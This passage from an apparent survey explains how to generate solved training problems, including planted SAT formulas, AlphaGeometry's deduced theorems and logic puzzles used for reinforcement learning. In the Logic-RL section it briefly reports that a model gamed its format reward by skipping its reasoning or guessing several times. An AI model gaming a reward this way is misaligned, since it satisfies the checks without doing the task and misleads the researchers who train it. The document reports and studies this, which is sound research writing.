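Of the 21 literals, 12 agree with the hidden assignment, a share of 4/7. A variable that is true in the hidden assignment therefore appears about four times without "not" for every three times with it. *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990) describes the obvious attack, setting each variable by majority vote over its appearances. Near the density of 4.27, a typical variable appears about 13 times, and the vote for such a variable is correct about 70% of the time. With 101 appearances, it is correct about 93% of the time. Once the number of clauses reaches a suitable multiple of $n \ln n$, the vote almost certainly recovers the whole assignment.

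At lower densities, the same bias helps programs that search step by step. One such program, WalkSAT, starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a clause that fails and flips one of its variables. Early in the search, a flip sets the variable to its hidden value with probability 4/7 and moves it away from that value with probability 3/7, so every seven flips bring the program one variable closer to the hidden assignment on average.

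Simple planting also skews the sample of solvable formulas towards those with many solutions. A formula with 1,000 satisfying assignments can be generated from any of them, so it is 1,000 times as likely to appear as a formula of the same size with only one.

### Balancing the literals

One repair is to hide two opposite assignments. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005) draw only clauses that hold under both the hidden assignment and its complement, which flips every variable. This excludes clauses whose three literals are all true or all false under the hidden assignment. The six remaining true/false patterns contain nine true and nine false literals in total, so a majority vote gives no information. In tests with four solvers, these formulas were about as hard as random ones with nothing planted.

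The formulas now leak information through pairs of literals. Each clause has either one or two true literals, so only one of its three pairs has matching truth values, whereas half the pairs in a purely random clause would match on average. By counting how pairs of variables appear together, a program can work out which variables share a value in the hidden assignment. Abadi and colleagues had already described this attack, which needs on the order of $n^2 \ln n$ clauses because there are so many pairs. WalkSAT can solve these formulas with far fewer clauses. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2007) reports that WalkSAT's running time on them grows only polynomially. Once a few variables happen to agree with one of the two hidden assignments, the variables that share clauses with them tend to agree with it too.

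Jia and colleagues instead hide a single assignment and make clauses with many true literals rarer. A clause with $t$ true literals gets a weight of $q^t$, where $q$ is a number below 1. Multiplying the rows of the table by these weights gives the condition for equal numbers of true and false literals:

$$3q + 6q^2 + 3q^3 = 6q + 3q^2$$

Dividing by $3q$ and rearranging gives $q^2 + q - 1 = 0$, so $q = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, or about 0.618. With this value of $q$, 57% of the clauses have one true literal, 35% have two and 7% have three.

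The balanced formulas were hard for all the solvers in the study. For zChaff, which searches by trying values and backtracking, they were about as hard as random formulas. Survey propagation, a method from statistical physics, failed at about 4.25 clauses per variable, the same density at which it fails on random formulas, even though every planted formula had a solution. With simple planting, it had worked up to a density of 5.6. WalkSAT's running time on the balanced formulas grew exponentially with the number of variables.

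With a smaller $q$, most literals disagree with the hidden assignment. Jia and colleagues call these formulas deceptive. With 200 variables, $q = 0.4$ and more than five clauses per variable, WalkSAT typically used up its limit of 100 million flips. At lower densities the formulas were easy, because they had other solutions in the direction the literals favoured.

Deceptive formulas would make poor training material, at least if the generator always used the same $q$. At $q = 0.3$, about 57.6% of the literals disagree with the hidden assignment, a slightly stronger bias than in simple planting, where 57.1% agree with it. WalkSAT fails on these formulas because its strategy is fixed, but a model trained on thousands of them could learn to set each variable against the majority of its literals. The same concern applies to p-hidden, a later method that sets the shares of clauses with one, two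 and three true literals separately. *Community-based 3-SAT Formulas with a Predefined Solution* (2019) reports that its formulas can be even harder for local search programs such as WalkSAT.

The balanced setting has a weakness too. At $q = 0.618$, single literals reveal nothing about the hidden assignment, but the two literals in a pair match only 38% of the time. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) cites an algorithm by Flaxman that recovers the hidden assignment from such formulas when the number of clauses is a large enough multiple of $n \log n$. Balanced formulas are therefore hard only when they have fairly few clauses.

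### Quiet planting

A planted solution is quiet if the problem around it looks like a random problem with nothing planted. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, showed that a simple generator can do this for graph colouring. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. The generator gives each point a random colour, then adds links at random between points of different colours.

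This works because of a symmetry. Belief propagation is an algorithm that repeatedly updates estimates of how likely each colour is at each point, using the estimates at neighbouring points. On a random network, the estimates settle on equal chances for every colour at every point. Equal chances are also a stable outcome on the planted network if it doesn't have too many links, so nothing in a point's neighbourhood favours its hidden colour. In a test with five colours and 100,000 points, a local search program made the same progress on planted and random networks.

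Adding links eventually makes the hidden colouring easier to find. Belief propagation starts to move towards it when the average number of links per point passes $(\text{colours} - 1)^2$, which is 16 for five colours. In a range just below that limit, random networks have no valid colouring, the planted ones have one, and none of the algorithms that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried could find it in a reasonable time. With three colours there is no hard range, and planted problems are easy at every density.

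The method doesn't carry over directly to SAT. In a random formula, some variables happen to appear mostly with "not" and others mostly without it, so belief propagation doesn't settle on equal chances. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) addresses this case. Feldman and colleagues then measured how quiet a planting is by a number $r$, the smallest number of literals in a clause that must be examined together to reveal a statistical pattern. Simple planting has $r = 1$. Hiding the complement and balancing with $q = 0.618$ both give $r = 2$, because a pattern first appears in pairs of literals. In general, known algorithms need about $n^{r/2}$ clauses to recover the assignment, up to logarithmic factors.

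To get $r = 3$ with three-literal clauses, a generator can allow only clauses with one or three true literals. Half of the literals are then true and half of the pairs match, so the only pattern left is that the number of true literals is always odd. But this makes each clause a linear equation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or not y or z" becomes the statement that $x + (1-y) + z$ is odd. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds a solution efficiently.

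The usual remedy is to add noise by mixing in some clauses drawn without regard to the hidden assignment. Elimination breaks down when even a few of its equations are wrong. But one in eight of these clauses contradicts the hidden assignment, so the generator no longer has an answer that satisfies the whole formula, and the training task loses the guarantee that made planting attractive. Longer clauses offer a compromise. According to Feldman and colleagues, clauses of $k$ literals allow planting with $r = k - 1$ that keeps the guarantee without turning every clause into an equation.

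Our confidence in quietness should depend on which attacks it rules out. Feldman and colleagues proved limits for statistical algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the clauses, such as how often two literals match. Many standard methods in optimisation and machine learning fit this description, but Gaussian elimination doesn't. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that when there is noise, no efficient algorithm of any kind can succeed with substantially fewer than $n^{r/2}$ clauses.

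These methods plant one solution. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, plant several and let the generator choose how the solutions differ. They use error-correcting codes, sets of strings of 0s and 1s in which any two differ in many places. A code of $2^t$ strings of length $k$, any two of which differ in at least $r$ places, allows up to $2^t - 1$ planted solutions. Within each clause of $k$ literals, any $r - 1$ signs then look like fair coin tosses.

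Allowing more solutions therefore makes them harder to hide. With seven literals per clause, the repetition code allows one solution, and any six signs look random. The simplex code allows seven solutions, but only three signs at a time look random. The Hamming code allows 15, but only two signs at a time look random. The researchers prove limits for statistical algorithms, but methods based on Gaussian elimination can solve their formulas unless the generator adds noise. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, has used the formulas to test solvers.

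The 2026 paper presents its method as the first for quietly planting more than one solution. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Generating Random SAT Instances*, had already planted several, but judged how well they were hidden by running two solvers. The 2026 paper's advance is its mathematical evidence that the solutions are hard to find.

### What it would take to hide an answer from everyone

A generator may produce problems that today's solvers can't solve but later ones can. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a generator draws a list of whole numbers, secretly picks some of them, and publishes the list with the total of the chosen numbers. The solver must find numbers on the list that add up to that total. Lagarias and Odlyzko found a sophisticated method that solves almost every such problem when the numbers are large enough, even though nothing in the problem seems to point to the secret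 choice.

In 1988, Abadi and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, defined as a game. The generator produces a problem of a given length and a solution, and an adversary, which can be any efficient program, is given only the problem. The adversary wins if it finds any valid solution, even one that differs from the generator's. A generator is invulnerable at level $\alpha$ if, for every such adversary, there are infinitely many problem lengths at which it wins with probability at most $1 - \alpha$.

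The definition also covers machine learning. An adversary may run the generator, collect many solved problems, train a neural network on them and apply the network to the new problem. If the whole procedure runs in polynomial time, it counts as one efficient program. Therefore, no feasible amount of training on an invulnerable generator's output would produce a model that reliably solves the generator's hard problems.

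Invulnerable generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, with matching conditions on how often attacks must fail. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on such functions. Given a one-way function $g$, a generator can draw a random $w$, compute $x = g(w)$ and pose the problem of finding an input that produces $x$, with $w$ as the known answer. Conversely, every generator turns a series of random coin tosses into a problem and its solution. If a program could use the problem to find a series of tosses that produces it, the program could rerun the generator on those tosses and read off a solution. The step from tosses to problem must therefore be one-way if the generator is invulnerable.

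Abadi and colleagues also proved that if any problem with efficiently checkable solutions has an invulnerable generator, then SAT has one. Factoring is a natural candidate for such a problem. A generator can multiply two large primes and write out the multiplication as a logic formula with the product filled in. Any satisfying assignment then gives two factors. The researchers also showed how to strengthen a weak generator by attacking its output and discarding the problems that the attack solves.

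Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether programs can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. Abadi and colleagues showed that even a proof that P and NP differ might not be enough, because a large family of standard proof techniques can't be used to derive the existence of an invulnerable generator from it. They also acknowledge that their definition guarantees nothing about problems of practical size.

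### Why no efficient generator covers a hard yes-or-no problem

A planted formula always has a solution, so a model trained only on planted formulas to predict whether a solution exists would learn to answer yes every time. The training data therefore needs unsatisfiable formulas too. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, construct both kinds without a solver. To make an unsatisfiable formula, they typically choose three variables and include all eight clauses that can be formed by negating some, all or none of them. Every assignment violates one of those eight clauses, so the formula can't have a solution whatever else it contains.

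Gal and colleagues' method takes about 9 milliseconds to make one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula with 250 variables, compared with about 4 seconds for drawing random formulas and running a modern solver. But the unsatisfiable formulas are easy to recognise, since a program only has to look for three variables that appear together in all eight combinations of negated and unnegated. Most random unsatisfiable formulas contain no such obvious contradiction. Gal and colleagues propose using their formulas to supplement solver-labelled data.

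A theorem shows that every fast generator must leave something out. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, consider programs that produce problems with correct yes-or-no labels. The argument runs as follows:

1. The program is efficient and uses random bits. The bits completely determine which problem and label it produces.
2. The bits therefore serve as a certificate for the label. Anyone who has the problem and the bits can rerun the program and see it produce that problem with that label. Since the program never mislabels anything, the label is correct.
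3. This holds for "no" labels as well as "yes" labels, so every problem the program can produce has a short, efficiently checkable certificate for its answer.
4. Suppose the program could produce every possible problem. Then every "no" would have a short certificate. For an NP-hard problem, meaning one at least as hard as SAT, this would imply that NP equals coNP.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. For SAT, a satisfying assignment certifies a "yes", but nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every "no". Most researchers believe the two classes differ. If they do, an efficient generator that labels its instances correctly cannot produce every instance of an NP-hard yes-or-no problem, and the instances it does produce form a sub-problem that is not NP-hard.

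This sub-problem can still be very hard, although Yehuda and colleagues are correct that it is strictly easier in terms of complexity classes. For example, the full list of a number's prime factors certifies whether or not the number has a factor below some limit, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding that list. The certificates don't help the model because it isn't given the generator's random bits.

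The sub-problem can also be trivial, and Yehuda and colleagues construct an extreme example. They start with an NP-hard set of strings, chosen so that efficient programs almost never produce a member. They then put a 0 or 1 in front of every string. The right answer is "yes" if the digit is 1 and the rest is outside the set, or if the digit is 0 and the rest is inside it. Because an efficient generator almost always produces strings whose remainder is outside the set, a model can score nearly 100% by reading only the first digit, even though the full problem is still NP-hard. Yehuda and colleagues suspect that many ordinary problems have milder versions of this defect, but they don't prove it.

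### An experiment with database queries

They tested their concern on query containment, an NP-complete problem from database theory. One query is contained in another if every result of the first is also a result of the second, whatever the database holds. For example, "trains from Paris on Monday" is contained in "trains from Paris". Each query in the experiment was a list of conditions that all had to hold, up to ten in one query and up to eight in the other.

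The researchers first drew a small set of query pairs and used an automatic theorem prover to label whether the first query in each pair was contained in the second, which was true for about half of them. They then made 99 variants of each pair by applying random changes that couldn't alter the label. For example, if the first query is contained in the second, adding a condition to the first only narrows its results, so it is still contained. They trained five recurrent neural networks on 15 million pairs each. The networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new pairs made by the same procedure from fresh starting examples.

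Accuracy fell on two test sets that came from other sources. One consisted of all 537,477,120 possible pairs of two-condition queries. Always answering "no" would score above 90% there, so even a high score would have meant little. Accuracy was lower still on the other set, which had 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other. One query was contained in the other in half of these pairs, as in the training data, and a solver had labelled each pair directly. Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the way the training data were made.

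That is a likely explanation, and something similar happened when Lample and Charton tested their integration models on each other's problems. But the second test set also contained only queries at the top of the size range, so part of the drop may come from size. Training a network on solver-labelled pairs without any variants would have separated the two causes. The drop doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns what happens as problems grow without limit. At any fixed size, a slow solver could in principle label everything, as it did for the two-condition pairs.

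### Searching needs less than deciding

The theorem assumes that the generator has to supply a label and that some of the labels are "no". In many training tasks, the model has to find a solution instead, so unsolvable problems are useless. Simple planting can produce every satisfiable formula, because any such formula can be generated from one of its own solutions. SAT therefore has a fast generator that covers all its solvable instances, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the obstacle comes only from the "no" instances. Whether every problem in NP has such a generator is an open question.

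A generator covers every solvable formula if each one has some chance of appearing, however small. The planted distribution strongly favours formulas with many solutions, so a model could do well on almost everything the generator produces and still fail on the formulas that rarely come up.

Reinforcement learning relaxes the requirements further, and Yehuda and colleagues exempt it from their result because it doesn't need labels. If a verifier checks assignments, the generator can draw clauses completely at random, without planting a solution that they could reveal. Almost all large formulas will have solutions if the generator stays somewhat below 4.27 clauses per variable, so the model wastes few attempts on unsolvable ones.

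A model's claim that a formula has no solution is also difficult to verify, because the verifier needs a proof before it can reward the claim. Unless NP equals coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof in any system with an efficient checker. Training can reward a model for finding solutions of any size, but it can reward a model for recognising that none exists only when the formula is small enough for a solver or has a manageable proof of unsatisfiability.

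A well-hidden answer can be too hard to train on, because a model learns nothing from a formula it never solves. If the model finds the solution by majority vote, it still gets full reward, because the verifier checks only the assignment, not the method. Useful formulas lie between these extremes, and their difficulty depends on the number of variables and clauses as well as on the planting. Random formulas with about four clauses per variable and no planted solution would be a good test of what the model learned, because a model that relied on the 4/7 bias would lose its advantage on them.

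## AlphaGeometry: deducing theorems first and posing them as problems afterwards

A generator can choose the answer to a logic formula by drawing a list of values at random, but the answer to a theorem is a proof, and random statements hardly ever form one. The generator can instead start from some conditions and deduce what follows, which gives it a proof of each conclusion. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, a prover for plane geometry, entirely on theorems generated this way. In 2024 it was the strongest system in its field, but general-purpose language models have since overtaken it.

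Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, wanted the model to learn to choose auxiliary constructions, the points or lines that many geometry proofs need but the problem doesn't mention. Once the right construction is in place, the rest of the proof is often routine, but there are infinitely many candidates, and earlier programs chose among them with hand-written rules. As with differentiation and integration, the generator works in the easy direction, adding points to a figure freely, and the model has to learn the hard direction, which is deciding which points are worth adding.

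### From a random figure to a training problem

The generator builds each figure one step at a time, choosing at random from a fixed list of constructions, such as the midpoint of two points or the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. Because each new point depends only on earlier ones, the conditions can't contradict each other.

A symbolic engine then deduces everything it can about the figure. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does that one". The other part turns equalities between angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination. For example, $a-b=b-c$ and $d-c=a-d$ imply $b=d$, since $b$ and $d$ are both half of $a+c$. The two parts alternate until neither produces anything new, which usually takes a few seconds.

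Suppose the generator draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC, marks the midpoint D of BC, and drops a perpendicular from B to the line AC, meeting it at E. The engine's deductions might include these:

1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint of BC.
2. Triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so their angles match.
3. Angle ABC equals angle ACB, by statement 2.
4. AD is perpendicular to BC, also by statement 2.
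5. A, B, D and E lie on one circle, because the angles ADB and AEB are both right angles.

The generator now picks a conclusion, say statement 3, and traces back the premises it rests on. Statement 3 depends on statement 2, which depends on AB = AC and on D being the midpoint of BC. The point E played no part, so it drops out. The proof does use D, but nobody needs D to draw the triangle or to state that its two angles are equal. The generator therefore moves D out of the premises and into the proof:

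```
Given:   triangle ABC with AB = AC
Prove:   angle ABC = angle ACB
Proof:   construct D, the midpoint of BC
         BD = DC
         triangles ABD and ACD match, so the angles are equal
```

A model that learns to write this proof has to come up with D on its own. If the generator had picked statement 5, it could not have left anything out of the problem statement, because the conclusion names D and E, and both depend on C.

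A hidden point is useful for training only if the engine can't reach the conclusion without it. The generator therefore removes different subsets of the auxiliary points and reruns the engine each time to check whether the proof still succeeds. Which constructions count as auxiliary depends on the engine. For example, an engine with a built-in rule about isosceles triangles would prove statement 3 without D, so the generator would discard D.

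This procedure avoids the usual limit of forward generation, which can pose only problems that its solver can already solve. The engine can prove the theorem only when D is in the figure, but the guarantee holds either way. An earlier generator by Firoiu and colleagues also deduced theorems to train a network, but according to Trinh and colleagues it could not introduce new objects.

Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and had about 100 million theorems after removing duplicates. About 9 million of them needed at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps. In principle, the same method works in any field that has a formal language, a way to sample premises, a deduction engine and a traceback procedure, but they warn that building a good engine for another field takes deep expertise.

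### Thirty olympiad problems

The model was a small transformer with 151 million parameters, trained first on all 100 million theorems and then fine-tuned on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. Given a new problem, the engine first tries to prove it without the model. If it fails, the model proposes a construction, and the engine adds it to the figure and tries again. The search keeps up to 512 partial attempts at once, with 32 proposals for each, and continues for up to 16 rounds.

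The test consisted of 30 geometry problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Trinh and colleagues reported these results:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing full proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
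| Engine with hand-written construction rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first training stage | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Trinh and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30 problems. Of the 25 that AlphaGeometry solved, the engine solved 14 by itself and needed the model's constructions for the other 11. Without the first training stage, which consists mostly of theorems with no hidden constructions, AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a model chooses better constructions when it has learned what the engine can deduce by itself. That is plausible, but a difference of four problems out of 30 is weak evidence. On a larger set of 231 mostly easier problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the hand-written rules solved 92.2%, a much smaller gap than on the 30.

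### Was the trained model necessary?

Wu's method, which converts a geometry problem into polynomial equations and manipulates them mechanically, turned out to be stronger than the table suggests. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it on a laptop. It solved 15 of the problems, 14 of them within five seconds. Two of the 15 were problems that AlphaGeometry had failed on. Combined with AlphaGeometry's engine, Wu's method solved 21 without a trained model.

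Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed a more serious challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Instead of using the model, they added points at random, rerunning the engine up to 4,096 times per problem, and solved 25 of the 30. They then favoured points with some visible coincidence, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle already in the figure, and solved 28.

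Their engine, however, ran about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could handle two differently named points that turn out to be the same. On a new set of 409 problems rated for difficulty from 1 to 7, random points solved 204 and AlphaGeometry 177, with a much smaller search than in the original experiments. Each solved 15 of the 136 problems rated 4 or above, so the whole difference came from the easier problems. The coincidence rules solved 35 of those 136.

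The fairest evidence for the model is still the original comparison on a single engine, where the model solved 25 problems and the hand-written rules solved 18. Duan and colleagues point out that those rules were rigid, so a better set might have matched the model. Neither paper compared the trained model with random points on the same engine and with the same number of attempts, a test that would show how much the training helped.

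Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs. A step in its solution to the first problem of 2020 assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. The researchers suspect a programming error. If that error is in the engine, some of the training theorems may have the same flaw, because the same engine produced them.

### AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe the successor system in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They kept the procedure but drew random figures up to twice the size and obtained proofs up to ten times as long. They also rebalanced the data so that half of the roughly 300 million theorems needed auxiliary constructions, up from 9%.

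Larger figures required a faster way to remove unnecessary points. Trying every subset of ten points can take 1,024 runs of the engine. The new generator goes through the points one at a time and drops each one the proof doesn't need, which takes ten runs. The proof needs every point that remains, though a smaller set might exist. A new version of the engine was also over 300 times as fast as the old one.

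The generator could now also produce theorems about movement. For each point, it records which other points determine its position. Suppose B and C are fixed, X can move, and A is the centre of the circle through B, C and X. The engine proves that AB = AC, and the record shows that A moves with X while B and C stay still. The generator combines these facts into the theorem that A moves along a fixed line as X moves.

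AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a set covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. The first AlphaGeometry solved 27 of them, and an average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the generator, because the language, engine, model and search all changed too.

The quantity of data seems to matter less than the totals suggest. The first AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of 30 problems when trained on a fifth of its data. One of the AlphaGeometry 2 models solved 27 of 50 after only 250 training steps. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports 22 of 30 from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fine-tuned on 100,000 generated problems. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 44 of 50 from InternGeometry, a language-model agent trained on 13,000 examples. General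 mathematical training may partly make up for having fewer examples. When Chervonyi and colleagues fine-tuned a model already trained on mathematics, it did better at first than one trained from scratch, but the two performed equally well by the end.

### Why random figures were good practice

The generated theorems don't look much like olympiad problems. Most lack the symmetry that people favour, and only about 0.05% of their proofs are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test. Lample and Charton's integration models failed when the training and test examples differed in length, but AlphaGeometry could still solve olympiad problems.

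Part of the reason is the language, whose first version has only nine kinds of statement, such as "these three points lie on a line" or "these two lengths are equal". Once someone has translated an olympiad problem into this language, it is made of the same kinds of statement as the training theorems, so the model never has to deal with unfamiliar wording. The notation itself is unimportant. When Chervonyi and colleagues converted all their training data into stock English phrases, the resulting model did equally well.

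The random figures also draw on human knowledge of geometry, because the list of constructions includes the centroid, the excentre and other points that geometers have found useful over centuries. Trinh and colleagues say their generator rediscovered some well-known theorems because of these ready-made constructions. Later systems extended the list. For example, the geometry program in *Seed-Prover* (2025) can construct in a single step the point where the outer common tangents of two circles meet.

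With more guidance, a generator can produce problems that people want to use. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) reports that a Chinese qualifying competition selected one problem from its system, TongGeometry, and that an American contest shortlisted two more. TongGeometry uses existing problems to guide its generation, so these results don't show whether purely random figures would yield problems of similar quality.

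The engine also makes the model's job much easier. The same deduction rules hold in random figures and olympiad problems, and the engine applies them at test time as it did during generation. A useless construction wastes some computing time but can't make a proof wrong, so the model needs only one good suggestion among many.

The models have learned to narrow the search for useful constructions, but they usually need many suggestions to find the right ones. Of the 42 problems that AlphaGeometry 2 solved, 26 required auxiliary constructions. When its models gave only their single most likely suggestion at each step, with no search, they solved two of the 26. With 32 varied suggestions they solved nine, and the full search solved all 26. The first AlphaGeometry depended less on the size of its search, since it still solved 21 of 30 problems when it kept 8 partial attempts instead of 512.

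### Translation and other limits

People translated the test problems into a formal language by hand. For instance, the goal "angles B and C are equal" becomes "eqangle b a b c c b c a". Chervonyi and colleagues tried to automate this with Google's Gemini model, which correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that their language can express. Duan and colleagues tried GPT-4o with a different geometry language, and fewer than 20% of problems were translated automatically and passed a numerical check.

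A translation can also lose part of the problem. In the first problem of 2004, AlphaGeometry's traceback showed that one premise was unnecessary, so the system had proved a more general theorem than the translated one. But the original problem also requires a certain point to lie between two others, which the general theorem doesn't guarantee.

The first version's language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the second version's could express 88%. The remaining 12% involve solid geometry, inequalities, nonlinear equations or an unspecified number of points. Of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry 2 left unsolved, six were outside its language. The other two can be solved with advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks. Without those techniques they need longer proofs and more constructions, but InternGeometry later solved both.

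At other times the model was the obstacle. *Newclid* (2024) reports that the original engine could prove the second problem of 2019 once people supplied three extra points that the model had failed to find.

Problems no longer had to be translated once general-purpose models became good enough. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, a companion system for other branches of mathematics, together solved four of the six problems. Experts had to translate the problems first, and although AlphaGeometry 2 found its proof within 30 seconds, the full set took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Gemini read the 2025 problems in ordinary English and solved five of six within the contest's 4.5 hours. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had achieved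 perfect scores (*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Gemini was trained partly on theorem-proving data and had access to a collection of good solutions, so its result can't show how much generated theorems contribute by themselves. AlphaGeometry isolates their effect much better, but only within geometry, because its original model can write only geometry.

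## Logic puzzles as the only training, mathematics as the test

Unlike AlphaGeometry, a general language model can be trained on generated puzzles and then tested on a different subject, such as mathematics. If its score rises, the training has transferred at level 4, from a generator to benchmarks written by people. Logic puzzles suit this experiment because they require little or no mathematical knowledge, but solving them still involves trying cases, checking them and discarding those that fail.

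### Knights and Knaves

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. For example, Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight." Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." There are four possibilities:

| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Consistent? |
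|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | False | No, both knights have lied |
| Knight | Knave | True | True | No, a knave has told the truth |
| Knave | Knight | False | True | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No, a knave has told the truth |

Zoey is therefore a knave and Oliver is a knight.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator for these puzzles. It draws a random statement for each person. The simplest statements say that someone is lying or telling the truth, and the generator combines them using "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". A solver then tries every combination of knights and knaves, and the generator keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works. With eight people there are 256 combinations, and about 30% of random puzzles pass.

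This is forward generation. Each puzzle is a small satisfiability problem, and every extra person doubles the solver's work. The number of people is also the main difficulty setting. Because each puzzle has only one solution, a verifier can safely compare attempts with the stored answer.

### Altering a puzzle to detect memorising

A model might solve a training puzzle by remembering its answer. To detect this, Xie, Huang and colleagues changed the puzzles slightly and tested the model again. Suppose Zoey now says, "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight." Oliver's statement still forces Zoey to be a knave, so her statement must be false, which makes Oliver a knave too. A model that has memorised the old answer will wrongly call Oliver a knight.

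The memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not after the change. If a model solves 80 of 100 original puzzles and still solves 60 of those 80 after the change, its score is 20%.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini and found that both models memorised a lot. The memorisation score reached about 50% on eight-person training puzzles. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models solved almost none of the puzzles.

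But the models also learned something they could use on new puzzles. After training on only the final answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually helped with puzzles of other sizes too. Over time, Llama failed on changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it solved, but its memorisation score still rose because it was solving more puzzles overall.

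The score can't fully distinguish memorising from unreliable reasoning, since a model that reasons correctly only half the time will also fail many altered puzzles. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is better evidence of memorising.

### Logic-RL: a few thousand puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven people. An attempt gained 1 point if its reasoning and answer were in the required places and lost 1 point otherwise. It gained another 2 points if it identified everyone correctly, lost 1.5 if it made any mistake, and lost 2 if the verifier could not find an answer. The researchers had to tighten the format rules repeatedly because the model got around them, for example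 by skipping the reasoning or guessing several times.

On new puzzles with two to eight people, average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in the training set, it rose from 1% to 67%. More surprisingly, accuracy also rose in mathematics, by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier American contest.

Both gains are relative, so a 125% gain could mean a rise from 4% to 9% or from 40% to 90%. Xie, Gao and colleagues conclude that the model developed abstract problem-solving skills, but they report no control run with a format-only reward. Other researchers have reported mathematics gains in Qwen models even with meaningless rewards, so some of the improvement may not come from the logic puzzles.

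The model's responses also grew from about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,000, and longer responses might help with mathematics whatever the model was trained on. But length alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a separate comparison, one model improved while its responses got slightly shorter, and another model's responses kept getting longer without any improvement.

Xie, Gao and colleagues also used the memorisation score to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Fine-tuning quickly raised the memorisation score but only slightly improved accuracy on new puzzles, while reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more with little memorising. Their summary, "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes", is too broad, because their fine-tuning data were the shortest correct answers from a model that could solve only about a fifth of the puzzles,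 and Xie, Huang and colleagues got large gains on new puzzles from fine-tuning alone.

### Enigmata: many puzzles and some mathematics

Enigmata, a collection released in 2025, covers 36 families of puzzles in seven categories. *SAT-RL* (2026) reports that Enigmata's test set has 1,901 puzzles, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, Hamiltonian paths and 60 Knights and Knaves puzzles. Enigmata's creators reported that puzzle training also improved performance in mathematics. However, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) points out that both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning included mathematics problems. This mathematics practice could explain some or all of the gain. Some of the puzzles also involve arithmetic, such as combining four numbers to make 24.

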